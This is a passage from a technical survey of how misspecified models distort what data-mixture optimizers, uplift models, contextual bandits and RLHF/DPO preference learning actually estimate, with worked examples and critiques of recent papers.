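| 7B, 800,000 | Development | 61.84 | 62.28 | 60.35 (DMO) |
| 0.5B, 100,000 | Unseen | 23.42 | 25.90 | 26.24 (RegMix) |
| 0.5B, 400,000 | Unseen | 24.26 | 26.93 | 27.08 (best small run) |
| 0.5B, 800,000 | Unseen | 25.02 | 25.04 | 26.49 (DMO) |
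| 7B, 800,000 | Unseen | 49.09 | 47.98 | 49.55 (equal shares) |

RegMix, DMO and DoReMi are earlier methods for choosing a data mixture. The "best small run" baseline reuses the mixture from the most successful of the 512 runs.

In every setting, one of the two CausalMix versions scores highest on the development benchmarks, but neither scores highest on the unseen benchmarks. At 7B, the search version beats RegMix by 62.28 to 60.14 on the development set but trails it by 47.98 to 48.12 on the unseen set. One would expect this pattern if optimization partly exploited features of the benchmarks in the reward. However, the differences are small, and Tang and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so chance may account for some of them. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that CausalMix "consistently outperforms strong baselines". In a later version, they wrote that it "remains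 competitive", which fits the table better.

The difference between the two versions of CausalMix may indicate how large the noise is. If both versions use the same slopes and all the slopes are positive, the best of 100,000 random mixtures should be close to the analytical solution. Yet the two versions' development scores differ by 2.7 points in the run with 400,000 examples.

The source of the gains also changes with model size. For the small model with 400,000 examples, the analytical version leads equal shares by 2.9 points, of which 2.6 come from TruthfulQA, the only safety benchmark in the development set. The small model's coding score is lower with the analytical version than with equal shares at all three data sizes. At 7B, the analytical version's coding score is almost 12 points higher, which accounts for its entire lead. The mixture transferred to the larger model, but apparently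 not because the effects measured on the small model stayed the same.

A second transfer test used a different data pool and a 4-billion-parameter model from another series. CausalMix scored 66.66 on coding and math, compared with 64.74 for the best small run and 61.40 for RegMix. CausalMix needed no new small runs, which would be a considerable advantage if the result held up in repeated tests.

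The ablation gives limited support to the causal part. At 7B, a plain model that predicts the development score from the mixture alone reaches 61.30, which beats RegMix by 1.16 points, probably because RegMix optimizes validation loss instead of benchmark scores. The full search version scores another 0.98 points higher. A model that predicts the score directly from both context and mixture does worse, at 59.65, which Tang and colleagues attribute to regularization bias.

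### Local slopes do not determine the mixture

Tang and colleagues describe the slopes as local, applying near the mixtures in the data. But the analytical formula depends on a feature of the slopes that local data cannot determine, a conclusion that follows from the algebra rather than from an experiment.

Since the shares add up to one, any small change in them satisfies $\sum_k dT_k = 0$. A small change in a log share is $dz_k = dT_k/T_k$, ignoring $\epsilon$, so

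$$\sum_k T_k\,dz_k = 0.$$

Adding $cT_k$ to each slope, for any constant $c$, therefore leaves the predicted effect of every small change the same. It can completely change the recommended mixture. With three domains that start at equal shares:

| Slopes | Predicted gain from moving to 35%, 33%, 32% | Recommended mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.081 | 42%, 33%, 25% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.085 | 50%, 33%, 17% |
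| 1, 0, −1 | 0.090 | 100%, 0%, 0% |

Small changes to the mixture would hardly distinguish these models, but optimizing one gives a fairly balanced mixture and optimizing another gives a single domain. Data from widely different mixtures can distinguish them, and the 512 runs may include enough such mixtures. The estimate then depends on the logarithmic form holding over the whole range, so it is no longer a local approximation.

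Negative slopes also cause a problem, because the predicted score would rise without limit as the domain's share approached zero if $\epsilon$ did not cap it. With a slope of −0.5, removing a domain that had a 20% share adds 2.7 points to the predicted score if $\epsilon$ is 0.001, and 6.1 points if $\epsilon$ is 0.000001. The logarithm usefully gives helpful data diminishing returns, but it also implies that the last traces of unhelpful data do the most harm.

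The introduction to the first version describes a cautious update within a trust region, a limit on how far the new mixture may move from the old, but neither formula for choosing the mixture contains such a limit. The analytical formula does not use the starting mixture, and the search formula does not use it to draw candidates. Averaging the top 100 candidates may reduce noise, but it does not keep the result near the data.

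### When the context reveals the action

The context variables in CausalMix are another problem. Tang and colleagues sampled the mixtures in advance, so confounding should again have been slight. All 512 training sets also came from one data pool, so if the three context statistics are averages over each training set, they differ between runs mainly because the mixtures differ.

If there were two domains, math and chat, average difficulty would determine the share of math almost exactly. Predicting the mixture from the context would then leave a residual too close to zero to estimate an effect. With five domains, four shares can vary freely, and three averages determine most of their variation. The remaining residual would come largely from one direction of change in the shares and from errors in predicting the mixture.

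This would also explain the direct predictor's poor result. To choose a mixture, it holds the context fixed at the full pool's value and varies the shares, which creates combinations that never occurred in the 512 runs. CausalMix makes a similar calculation, but its linear form may make the errors less erratic. Measuring the context separately within each domain, before any mixing, would avoid much of this problem.

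The choice of statistics also makes the results somewhat optimistic. Tang and colleagues tried most combinations of 30 available measures and kept the one whose predictions best matched the ranking of 64 held-out runs. There are 4,060 possible sets of three alone, and a rank correlation from 64 runs has a standard error of about 0.13 when there is no true relationship, so the best-scoring combination will usually predict new runs less well than its score suggests.

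### Uplift models for messages, promotions and prices

Companies also optimize uplift, the conditional effect of an offer or message on a customer. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes a model from the financial company Revolut that helps choose messages for people who abandoned a credit application. The area under its uplift curve was 163.7% larger than an internal baseline's. This was an offline test of ranking, so it does not show how much the messages would increase applications.

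*LCM-Promo* (2026) uses a fine-tuned language model to allocate promotions and reports offline results competitive with an uplift forest trained on randomized data. The model's response curve is monotonic by construction, which rules out some implausible estimates but also means the model cannot represent a discount that helps up to a point and puts customers off beyond it.

*Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (Feng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses about a million records from a randomized pricing trial at the Chinese retailer JD.com. A language model encodes each product's title, and a second model predicts the next day's sales value with and without a discount. The difference between the two predictions determines the product's rank. Because the trial assigned discounts at random, products that would have sold well anyway were no more likely to get one.

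Even when discounts are randomly assigned, a product's title can reveal the discount if someone adds "clearance" to it afterward. The model may then learn a shortcut that fails when it has to choose the discount itself. Feng and colleagues add a penalty that makes the discount harder to predict from the model's internal representation. On later data from the trial, the estimated effect among the top 30% of products exceeded the average effect by 0.258 with the penalty and by 0.106 without it. The paper does not establish that the real titles contained such leaks, so the penalty may have helped for another reason.

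The ranking has a different misspecification, which the paper acknowledges. The model predicts the logarithm of sales value, so ranking products by the predicted change may not rank them by extra revenue. If a discount raises one product's sales from 10 to 20 and another's from 1,000 to 1,200, the first has the larger change in logarithms, but the second brings in 20 times as much extra revenue. A policy that maximizes this reward can therefore favour products with low sales and large percentage gains.

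In a one-week online experiment, the complete pricing policy sold 5.45% more items than the control, and the total value of goods sold was 1.91% higher. The average value per item sold was therefore about 3.4% lower than in the control, so the effect on profit depends on costs that the reward did not include. Feng and colleagues caution that the experiment does not isolate the penalty's contribution. It is still the strongest evidence here that a policy built on estimated effects can work in practice, because it measured outcomes after deployment.

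## What happens when the policy also produces the next data?

The pricing system at JD.com learned from a finished trial. Many deployed systems keep learning while they run, so the policy's choices become the data for the next fit. The same happens when people rate a language model's latest answers. Effect models suit this setting in one respect, because the probability of every action taken is known and the baseline can be removed exactly. But if the model of the effect has the wrong form, the estimand changes whenever the policy changes, and a good policy can turn into a bad one even if the queries or prompts stay the same.

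### Modelling only the difference an action makes

In each round, a contextual bandit algorithm observes a context, picks an action, sees the outcome of only that action and updates its model. It has to balance using the action that looks best against trying others to learn more. If its total regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$, its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Most bandits predict the whole outcome, often with a linear formula. Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues (2017), in *Action Centered Contextual Bandits*, had a reason to avoid this. They worked on mobile health, where an app decides several times a day whether to suggest a walk. How much a person walks without a suggestion depends on many things the phone doesn't record, and it changes over time. The app may have only a few hundred decisions per person to learn from. But there is nearly always a "do nothing"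 action, and the extra walking due to a suggestion could plausibly follow a simple, stable formula. Their model is therefore

$$Y_t = g_t(X_t) + D_t\,s_t'\theta + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $s_t$ lists the features that may change the effect, such as location. The baseline $g_t$ can be any bounded function and can differ in every round.

The app itself sets $p_t$, the probability of sending a suggestion. It sends one with probability $p_t$, and then $D_t - p_t$ equals $1-p_t$. Otherwise $D_t - p_t$ equals $-p_t$. Averaging over the two cases gives

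$$E[(D_t - p_t)\,Y_t \mid X_t] = p_t(1-p_t)\,s_t'\theta.$$

The baseline has cancelled. If $p_t = 0.6$, the baseline is 5 and the effect is 0.2, the average is $0.24 \times 5.2 - 0.24 \times 5 = 0.048$, and dividing by 0.24 recovers 0.2. A baseline of 50 would give the same answer. The estimator combines all rounds so far:

$$\hat\theta = \Big(I + \sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\,s_t s_t'\Big)^{-1} \sum_t (D_t - p_t)\,s_t\,Y_t.$$

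This is close to the residual regression with a known propensity. The identity matrix $I$ is a small penalty that steadies the early estimates.

Greenewald and colleagues choose actions with Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible value of $\theta$ and acts as if it were true. They keep $p_t$ within fixed limits, 20% and 80% in their tests, so that users get neither too many messages nor too few. With $d$ effect features, total regret relative to the best policy that obeys the same limits is at most of order $d^2\sqrt{T}$. The regret of standard Thompson sampling can grow in proportion to $T$ when the baseline changes over time.

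They tested the method by replaying 33,797 recorded decision points from HeartSteps, a walking app that had sent suggestions at random 60% of the time. They estimated that the method would increase step counts by 3.9% over that random schedule, compared with 1.6% for standard Thompson sampling.

### Why the policy has to keep randomizing

Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis (2018) improved the bound to order $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms, in *Semiparametric Contextual Bandits*. That matches the best possible rate for ordinary linear bandits with many actions, so allowing an arbitrary baseline has almost no effect on the rate. They also use a stricter benchmark, a policy that can always choose the best action. They calculate that the earlier analysis would give regret of order $T^{2/3}$ against this benchmark. After 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 and $T^{2/3}$ is about 464.

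Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm, BOSE, drops every action that the data show to be worse and randomizes among the rest. With two actions, it picks each with probability 1/2 until it can rule one out. Some randomness is necessary because an adversary who controls the baseline can predict the choices of a fixed rule. The adversary can then subtract 1 from the baseline whenever the algorithm is about to pick the better action, so the algorithm receives a reward of zero in every round and learns nothing. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that algorithms with a fixed rule can lose at least $T/2$ in total. Few real baselines are adversarial, but the estimator fails under any fixed rule because $D_t - p_t$ is always zero.

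In simulations with ten features and two actions, BOSE did worst of five methods when the whole reward was linear. Adding a nonlinear baseline left BOSE's performance about the same but made three of the other methods much worse.

Later work refines the rate at which regret grows. *Experimental Design for Semiparametric Bandits* (2025) uses experimental design to choose the action probabilities, and obtains logarithmic regret when the best action's expected reward is clearly higher than the others'. Kim (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Best Arm Identification for Semiparametric Bandits*, cites a 2025 bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$ for actions whose features never change.

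### A wrong baseline is harmless, a wrong effect is not

The earlier formula for the residual regression contained the product of the outcome error $a(X)$ and the action error $b(X)$. A bandit's action probabilities are known, so $b(X)$ is zero and so is the product. This leaves no bias with any outcome prediction, even one that is zero everywhere.

It does leave noise. In *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting*, Lin, Yang and Mo (2026) simulated offers to employers on LinkedIn, from a free trial to a $200 credit, under a fixed budget. They used real features and invented outcomes, and ran 32 repetitions of 6,000 rounds. Their action-centered bandit had a total regret of 498, compared with 620 for the best method that modelled rewards, even though both used the same baseline estimate. When they stopped subtracting that estimate from the outcomes in their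 own method, its regret rose by 338. The simulated effects were exactly linear, as the method assumes, so the comparison tests only robustness to a wrong baseline.

Nothing cancels an error in the form of the effect. A restricted effect model fitted with the R-learner still converges to the closest approximation under the overlap weights. If the analyst pools $T$ rounds with plenty of data in each, the weight on context $x$ is

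$$W_T(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x)(1-p_t(x)).$$

The policy now determines these weights. While it chooses both actions equally often in a context, each round there adds 0.25 to that context's weight. Once it chooses one action 99% of the time, each round adds 0.0099, about 25 times less. If it always chooses the same action, the context adds nothing. A fit to recent data alone then gives that context no weight, and in a fit to all the data, the context's share of the total weight keeps shrinking.

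In *Flexible and Efficient Contextual Bandits with Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Oracles*, Carranza, Krishnamurthy and Athey (2023) describe a bandit that accepts any estimator that minimizes the R-learner's loss. They see it as an advantage that this loss favors accuracy in contexts where the policy has not yet settled on an action. That works well if the model can represent the true effect. If the model is too restricted to do so, the policy keeps using the fitted formula in contexts where it has settled on an action, even after those contexts have stopped influencing the fit.

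### Three rounds with a straight line

Suppose short, medium and long queries are equally common, and the detailed prompt changes their scores by +0.6, −0.6 and +2 points. The effect model is linear in query length, coded 0, 1 and 2. The policy uses the detailed prompt on 99% of queries where the estimated effect is above 1 point, 1% of those where it is below −1, and half of the rest. Each round has enough queries to make sampling noise negligible, and the company refits the model to the latest round's data. The three figures in each cell are for short, medium and long queries.

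| Round | Use of detailed prompt | Share of weight | Effects fitted afterwards | Average gain over plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% | −0.03, +0.67, +1.37 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 50%, 50%, 99% | 49%, 49%, 2% | +0.47, −0.35, −1.17 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 50%, 50%, 1% | 49%, 49%, 2% | +0.47, −0.35, −1.17 | 0.01 |

The first fit correctly finds a large gain on long queries, and the policy acts on it. Long queries then have almost no weight, so the second line is fitted mostly to short and medium queries. That line slopes downward and, when extended to long queries, predicts a large loss. From round 3 on, the policy withholds the detailed prompt from the queries that benefit most from it. Long queries still have almost no weight, so every later round produces the same line.

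Fitting the line to all past rounds prevents this trap, but the policy still doesn't settle. After round 2, the estimate for long queries is 0.94, just under the threshold, so the policy again assigns their prompts by coin toss. That raises the weight on long queries and lifts the estimate above 1 again. The policy keeps switching, and in the long run about 72% of long queries get the detailed prompt.

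Keeping each prompt's probability within the mobile health study's limits of 20% and 80% would also prevent the trap. A context where the policy has settled on one prompt then keeps a weight of at least 0.16 per round, compared with 0.25 for an undecided one. Refitting the line to each round alone gives an estimated effect of 1.10 on long queries every time, and the policy keeps using the detailed prompt on 80% of them. The average gain is 0.53.

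### Regret that grows with every round

Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, give a general guarantee for wrong models. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error of the best model in the class, measured for the worst available action in each round and averaged over rounds as a root mean square. For linear models with $d$ features, their algorithm has a total regret of order

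$$d\sqrt{T} + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T,$$

again ignoring logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning. The second is the cost of misspecification, and it grows in proportion to both $\varepsilon$ and the number of rounds. With $K$ separate actions, the second term is $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$. Lattimore and colleagues had proved in 2020 that no algorithm can avoid the second term for linear models in the worst case.

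With $d = 16$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and losses between −1 and 1, the misspecification term is 0.2 per round, ignoring constants. The learning term falls to the same level after 6,400 rounds and to 0.016 after a million. From then on, only a better model can lower the bound much. A richer model has a smaller $\varepsilon$ but usually takes more data to learn.

This is a worst case. A model that gets every sign right can have a large $\varepsilon$ and no lasting regret. The benchmark is also demanding, because it is the best policy of any kind, not the best one the model could produce. But the guarantee applies to an algorithm that explores more when misspecification is larger, and a standard bandit with the same model may do worse. Because $\varepsilon$ is hard to measure without knowing the truth, Foster and colleagues run about $\log T$ copies of their algorithm, each tuned to a different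 $\varepsilon$, and use a second bandit to choose among them.

Their $\varepsilon$ includes errors in the baseline. Carranza and colleagues get a similar term, $\sqrt{KB}\,T$, where $B$ measures only how badly the class fits the effects under the least favourable action probabilities. They prove that $B$ is never larger than the corresponding squared error for a reward model from the same class. Their algorithm also tracks its cumulative reward and returns permanently to an earlier policy if the reward drops below a lower bound computed from past rounds. In the example with three query lengths, this check should eventually detect the fall from 0.66 to 0.01.

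Their experiments use two actions, 100 features, 10,000 rounds and 25 repetitions. With a linear effect and a baseline that jumps, the reward-based bandit did little better than random choice, and the effect-based one did noticeably better. When they added a sine curve to both the effect and the baseline, both bandits did worse, but the effect-based one recovered with a penalty that removes unhelpful features. This is weak evidence about wrong effect models, because the added curve is almost a straight line over most of the data. The sine applies to the product of two random unit vectors in 100 dimensions, which is typically about 0.1 in size, and there it differs from a straight line by less than 0.0002. By the same reasoning, the baseline jumps in fewer than 1% of contexts, so it is unclear why the reward-based bandit did so badly.

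### One environment, two final policies

*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026) shows that early luck can determine which policy a misspecified bandit ends up with. In its example, two contexts, $x=-4$ and $x=1$, are equally likely. One action earns 1/2 on average in both contexts, and the other earns 1/12. The bandit is LinUCB, a standard method that picks the action with the highest optimistic prediction. It models each action's reward as a slope times $x$, with no constant term, so it cannot represent a reward that is the same in both contexts. Guo and Xu ran it 2,500 times for 10,000 steps each, giving each action at least a 1% chance of being chosen at every step. Across runs, the fitted slopes clustered around two separate values, and so did the final probabilities of each action at $x=-4$.

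The arithmetic explains why. If an action earns $m$ on average and a share $q$ of its cases come from $x=-4$, its fitted slope is

$$m\,\frac{1-5q}{1+15q}.$$

Suppose the better action gets 99% of the cases at $x=-4$ and the worse one gets 99% of those at $x=1$. The slopes are then −0.12 for the better action and +0.07 for the worse one. At $x=-4$ the predictions are 0.50 and −0.28, which favour the better action, and at $x=1$ they are −0.12 and 0.07, which favour the worse one. The policy therefore reproduces the data that led to it. The reverse assignment gives slopes of +0.41 and −0.02 and also sustains itself. Both policies use the worse action in half of all rounds, which is no better than choosing at random.

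LinUCB models rewards. An action-centered model with a constant term would get this example right, because the difference in reward between the actions is the same in both contexts. Without the constant term, it would still choose the worse action at $x=1$, because centering removes the baseline but doesn't add the term missing from the effect.

### Keeping the estimand still

Guo and Xu's main remedy is to divide each case by the probability of the action it received, which cancels the policy's influence on the weights. They propose this for analysing data after an experiment, but a policy could use the same correction while it learns. In the example with three query lengths, every round would then produce the same line as the first, and long queries would keep the detailed prompt. The estimates would be noisier, because each long query that got the plain prompt would count 100 times. In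 Guo and Xu's simulation, the weighted estimate was correct on average, but its errors were not normally distributed because the policy had two possible endpoints, which makes standard confidence intervals unreliable.

They also recommend policies that change gradually with the estimate. Boltzmann exploration, for example, chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{s/\gamma}$, where $s$ is the action's score and a larger $\gamma$ makes the probabilities more even. They prove that such policies converge under a wrong model if the rule is smooth enough and every action keeps a fixed minimum probability, but the final policy may still be a poor one. Enforcing the minimum also directly reduces performance on long queries, by 0.02 points per query at 1% and 0.4 points at 20%.

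A company can also let the bandit finish and then learn a new policy from its records. Zhan, Ren and colleagues (2021) do this in *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, using doubly robust scores and giving less weight to rounds in which some action could have had a very small probability. In their experiments, this method found a nearly optimal policy even when a misspecified bandit had rarely tried the good actions.

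The amount the bandit explored limits how well any such method can do. If every action had a probability of at least $g_t$ in round $t$, the worst-case regret of the learned policy is at least of order $\sqrt{k/\sum_t g_t}$, where $k$ measures the complexity of the policy class. With a constant minimum of 1%, the sum reaches 100 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing. If the minimum falls as $1/t^2$, the sum never exceeds 1.65, and in the worst case no amount of data is enough to find a nearly optimal policy.

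## What does a reward model trained on comparisons estimate?

People who rate a language model's answers usually see two answers and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices and train the language model to score highly on it. Like an estimated effect, the fitted reward converges to an estimand as the data grow. When the reward model is misspecified, that estimand depends on which answers the developers compared and can rank a worse answer above a better one.

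Two kinds of misspecification can cause this. Raters may differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture, or the model may be too restricted to represent the true reward.

### From choices to a reward to a policy

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a reward $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

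$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A one-point lead in reward means winning 73% of comparisons, and a two-point lead means winning 88%. These percentages depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps. The developer first chooses the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. The second step trains a policy $\pi$ to maximize

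$$E_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. If the policy can take any form, the solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

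where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to any other answer by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.5$, it multiplies them by about 7.4.

### When raters disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes one reward per answer, but raters have different needs and tastes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others.

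The proof is short. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) \qquad \text{for every answer } a.$$

The model therefore predicts exactly as many wins for each answer as it had. An answer with a higher fitted reward has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. The ranking stays the same if the developer adds a penalty on large rewards, as the paper does.

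An example from the paper's proofs shows how much this ranking can differ from one based on average usefulness. Answer A has a usefulness of 10 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest. Answer B has a usefulness of 3 for 90% of raters and 1 for the rest, and answer C has a usefulness of 2 for everyone. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of its comparisons with C, while B wins 90% of its comparisons with C.

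| Answer | Average usefulness | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

A is the most useful answer on average and wins a majority of comparisons against each of the others, but B gets the highest reward. A policy that always gave B would have an average usefulness of 2.8, compared with 6 for A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the result by rewriting the Borda count as the average, over raters, of an answer's percentile in each rater's own ranking of the compared answers. A rater who values A at 10 ranks it first of three, and A would count just as much if that rater valued it at 3.1. Strong preferences held by a minority can therefore get too little weight. In the paper's hypothetical example, an admissions chatbot stops mentioning grants for low-income students because most of its raters are from richer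 families.

Comparisons alone cannot fix this in general. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of raters and −1 to the rest, for an average of +1. If the second answer were instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1, but raters would still split evenly between the two answers. No algorithm given only the choices can tell these cases apart. Except for some unusual distributions, the fitted ranking does match average usefulness if raters' deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each answer.

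### The set of compared answers

The Borda count measures an answer against the others in the data, so changing the others can change the ranking. In the example, B gets the highest reward when the data include C, which has the lowest average usefulness. If the developer drops C, only the comparison of A and B remains, and A gets the higher reward.

The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. With unequal frequencies, the model still matches each answer's number of wins, but the answers face different mixes of opponents, so the ranking may not follow the Borda count. In the example, A and B have equal rewards when the developer compares them one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs. Above that frequency, A has the higher reward.

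Developers often draw both answers from the starting model, so that model helps determine the estimand, much as a logging policy does. The estimand depends on the starting model even if the reward model has a separate parameter for every answer, because no three rewards can reproduce all three win rates in the example. In this respect, comparisons are worse than the R-learner, whose weights no longer affect the estimand once the effect model is fully flexible.

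Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the 60% who love A rank B second. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, B would win only 30% of its comparisons with C, and A would have the highest Borda count.

### An early test on a language model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context with Meta's Llama 2 and a set of comparisons from Anthropic in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They measured safety with 187 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful answer. They also tried reward models that give each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single number, so an answer that divides raters gets a wide distribution.

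| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution over ten values, scored by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring answers by a pessimistic estimate roughly halved the failure rate compared with the ordinary combined model, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. However, the researchers had made the conflict sharper than in the original data. The models could at first infer from the prompt which standard the rater had used, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. They tested only which answer the reward model scored higher, and did not train a policy on it.

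### When the model cannot represent the reward

Now suppose all raters share one reward and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The fit can still go wrong if the model is too restricted. This matters most for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to avoid training a separate reward model. DPO solves the formula for the best policy for the reward:

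$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. DPO puts the first term, the policy's implicit reward, into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the choices.

The derivation assumes that the policy can take any form, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO converges to in that case. Let $n_{ab}$ be the number of times raters compared answers $a$ and $b$, $p_{ab}$ the true probability that $a$ wins, and $p_{ab}(r)$ the probability implied by a reward $r$. DPO finds the implicit reward that minimizes

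$$\sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ab} \,\|\, p_{ab}(r)\big),$$

summed over all prompts. This is a projection of the true reward onto the rewards that the policy class can express, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. If the class contains the true reward, every weighting gives the same answer. Otherwise the weights determine the policy.

### A policy worse than the starting model

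The paper's example has one prompt, three answers and a policy with a single parameter:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{(e^\theta,\; e^{-\theta},\; 1)}{e^\theta + e^{-\theta} + 1}.$$

The starting model has $\theta = 0$ and gives each of the three answers with equal probability. The true rewards, up to a constant, are 1, 2 and 0, so the second answer is best. The implicit rewards, also up to a constant, are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0. A policy of this form can make the first answer more likely than the third only by making the second less likely than the third.

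If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, the data mostly record that the first is better. DPO fits this by making $\theta$ positive, which lowers the probability of the best answer. With $\beta = 1$ and unlimited data:

| Policy | $\theta$ | Probability of each answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 |
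| DPO, 90% of comparisons between the first and third, 5% for each other pair | +0.60 | 54%, 16%, 30% | 0.87 |
| Best policy of this form, given the true rewards | −1.00 | 9%, 66%, 25% | 1.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO reverses the order of the two best answers and does worse than no training. The reversal begins when comparisons between the first and third answers make up about 65% of the data and the other two pairs are equally common. The starting model gives every answer a good chance, so poor coverage is not the cause.

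### Adding offsets to the implicit reward

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO. It uses the fact that many different rewards lead RLHF to the same policy when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the starting model. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of the first two answers doesn't change the best $\theta$, because a small change in $\theta$ moves probability between those two and barely affects the third.

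AuxDPO gives each answer an adjustable offset $\delta$ in addition to its implicit reward. It permits only offsets that would not change the RLHF policy, which requires

$$E_{\pi_0}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

With an offset of $t$ for the first two answers, the model's rewards in the example are $\beta\theta + t$, $-\beta\theta + t$ and 0. These equal 1, 2 and 0 when $t = 1.5$ and $\beta\theta = -0.5$, regardless of how often raters compared each pair. The resulting $\theta$ matches the best value exactly only in the limit of large $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, AuxDPO gives $\theta = -0.050$, and the best value is about −0.053. At $\beta = 1$, AuxDPO gives $\theta = -0.5$, which yields an average reward of 1.20, and the best value is −1.0.

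The paper's main experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

| Training data | Before training | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preference data | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Other questions from MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also beat two other variants of DPO in both settings, but one of those variants did better than AuxDPO on a smaller Llama model in a test with general preference data. AuxDPO had a clear advantage in further experiments where the researchers trained only a small part of the network. This fits the explanation that DPO's policy class is too restricted.

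The theory doesn't fully explain the gains for large models, though. A model with billions of parameters has far more parameters than a training batch has answers. The gradients for those answers are therefore usually linearly independent, so only offsets of zero satisfy the condition within a batch. The implementation for large models replaces the condition with a penalty and keeps the offsets from vanishing, so the proof doesn't cover it directly.

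### Does a separate reward model avoid the problem?

Two-stage RLHF also projects the true reward onto a restricted class when its reward model is misspecified. Its advantage over DPO is that the reward model can have a different form from the policy. In the example with three answers, a reward model with a free parameter for each answer recovers the true rewards for any mix of pairs, and the second step then finds the best available $\theta$. If the reward model could express only rewards of the form $(s, -s, 0)$, RLHF would make the same mistake as DPO.

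Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods with unlimited data and exact optimization. They measure performance by the true reward minus the penalty for drifting:

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Both methods find the best policy | DPO is at least as good |
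| **Policy class does not** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win; they tie if both classes express the same rewards |

Collecting new comparisons from the policy as it trains does not always close DPO's gap when the policy class is too small. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy class that is too small is the more likely problem for language models. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, but a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its probability for each token has to reflect the rewards of all the ways the answer might continue.

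The experiments tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. RLHF with the true reward beat DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO beat RLHF when the whole policy was trainable and the reward model was weak. Both results agree with the table, but they come from one small model and three random seeds.

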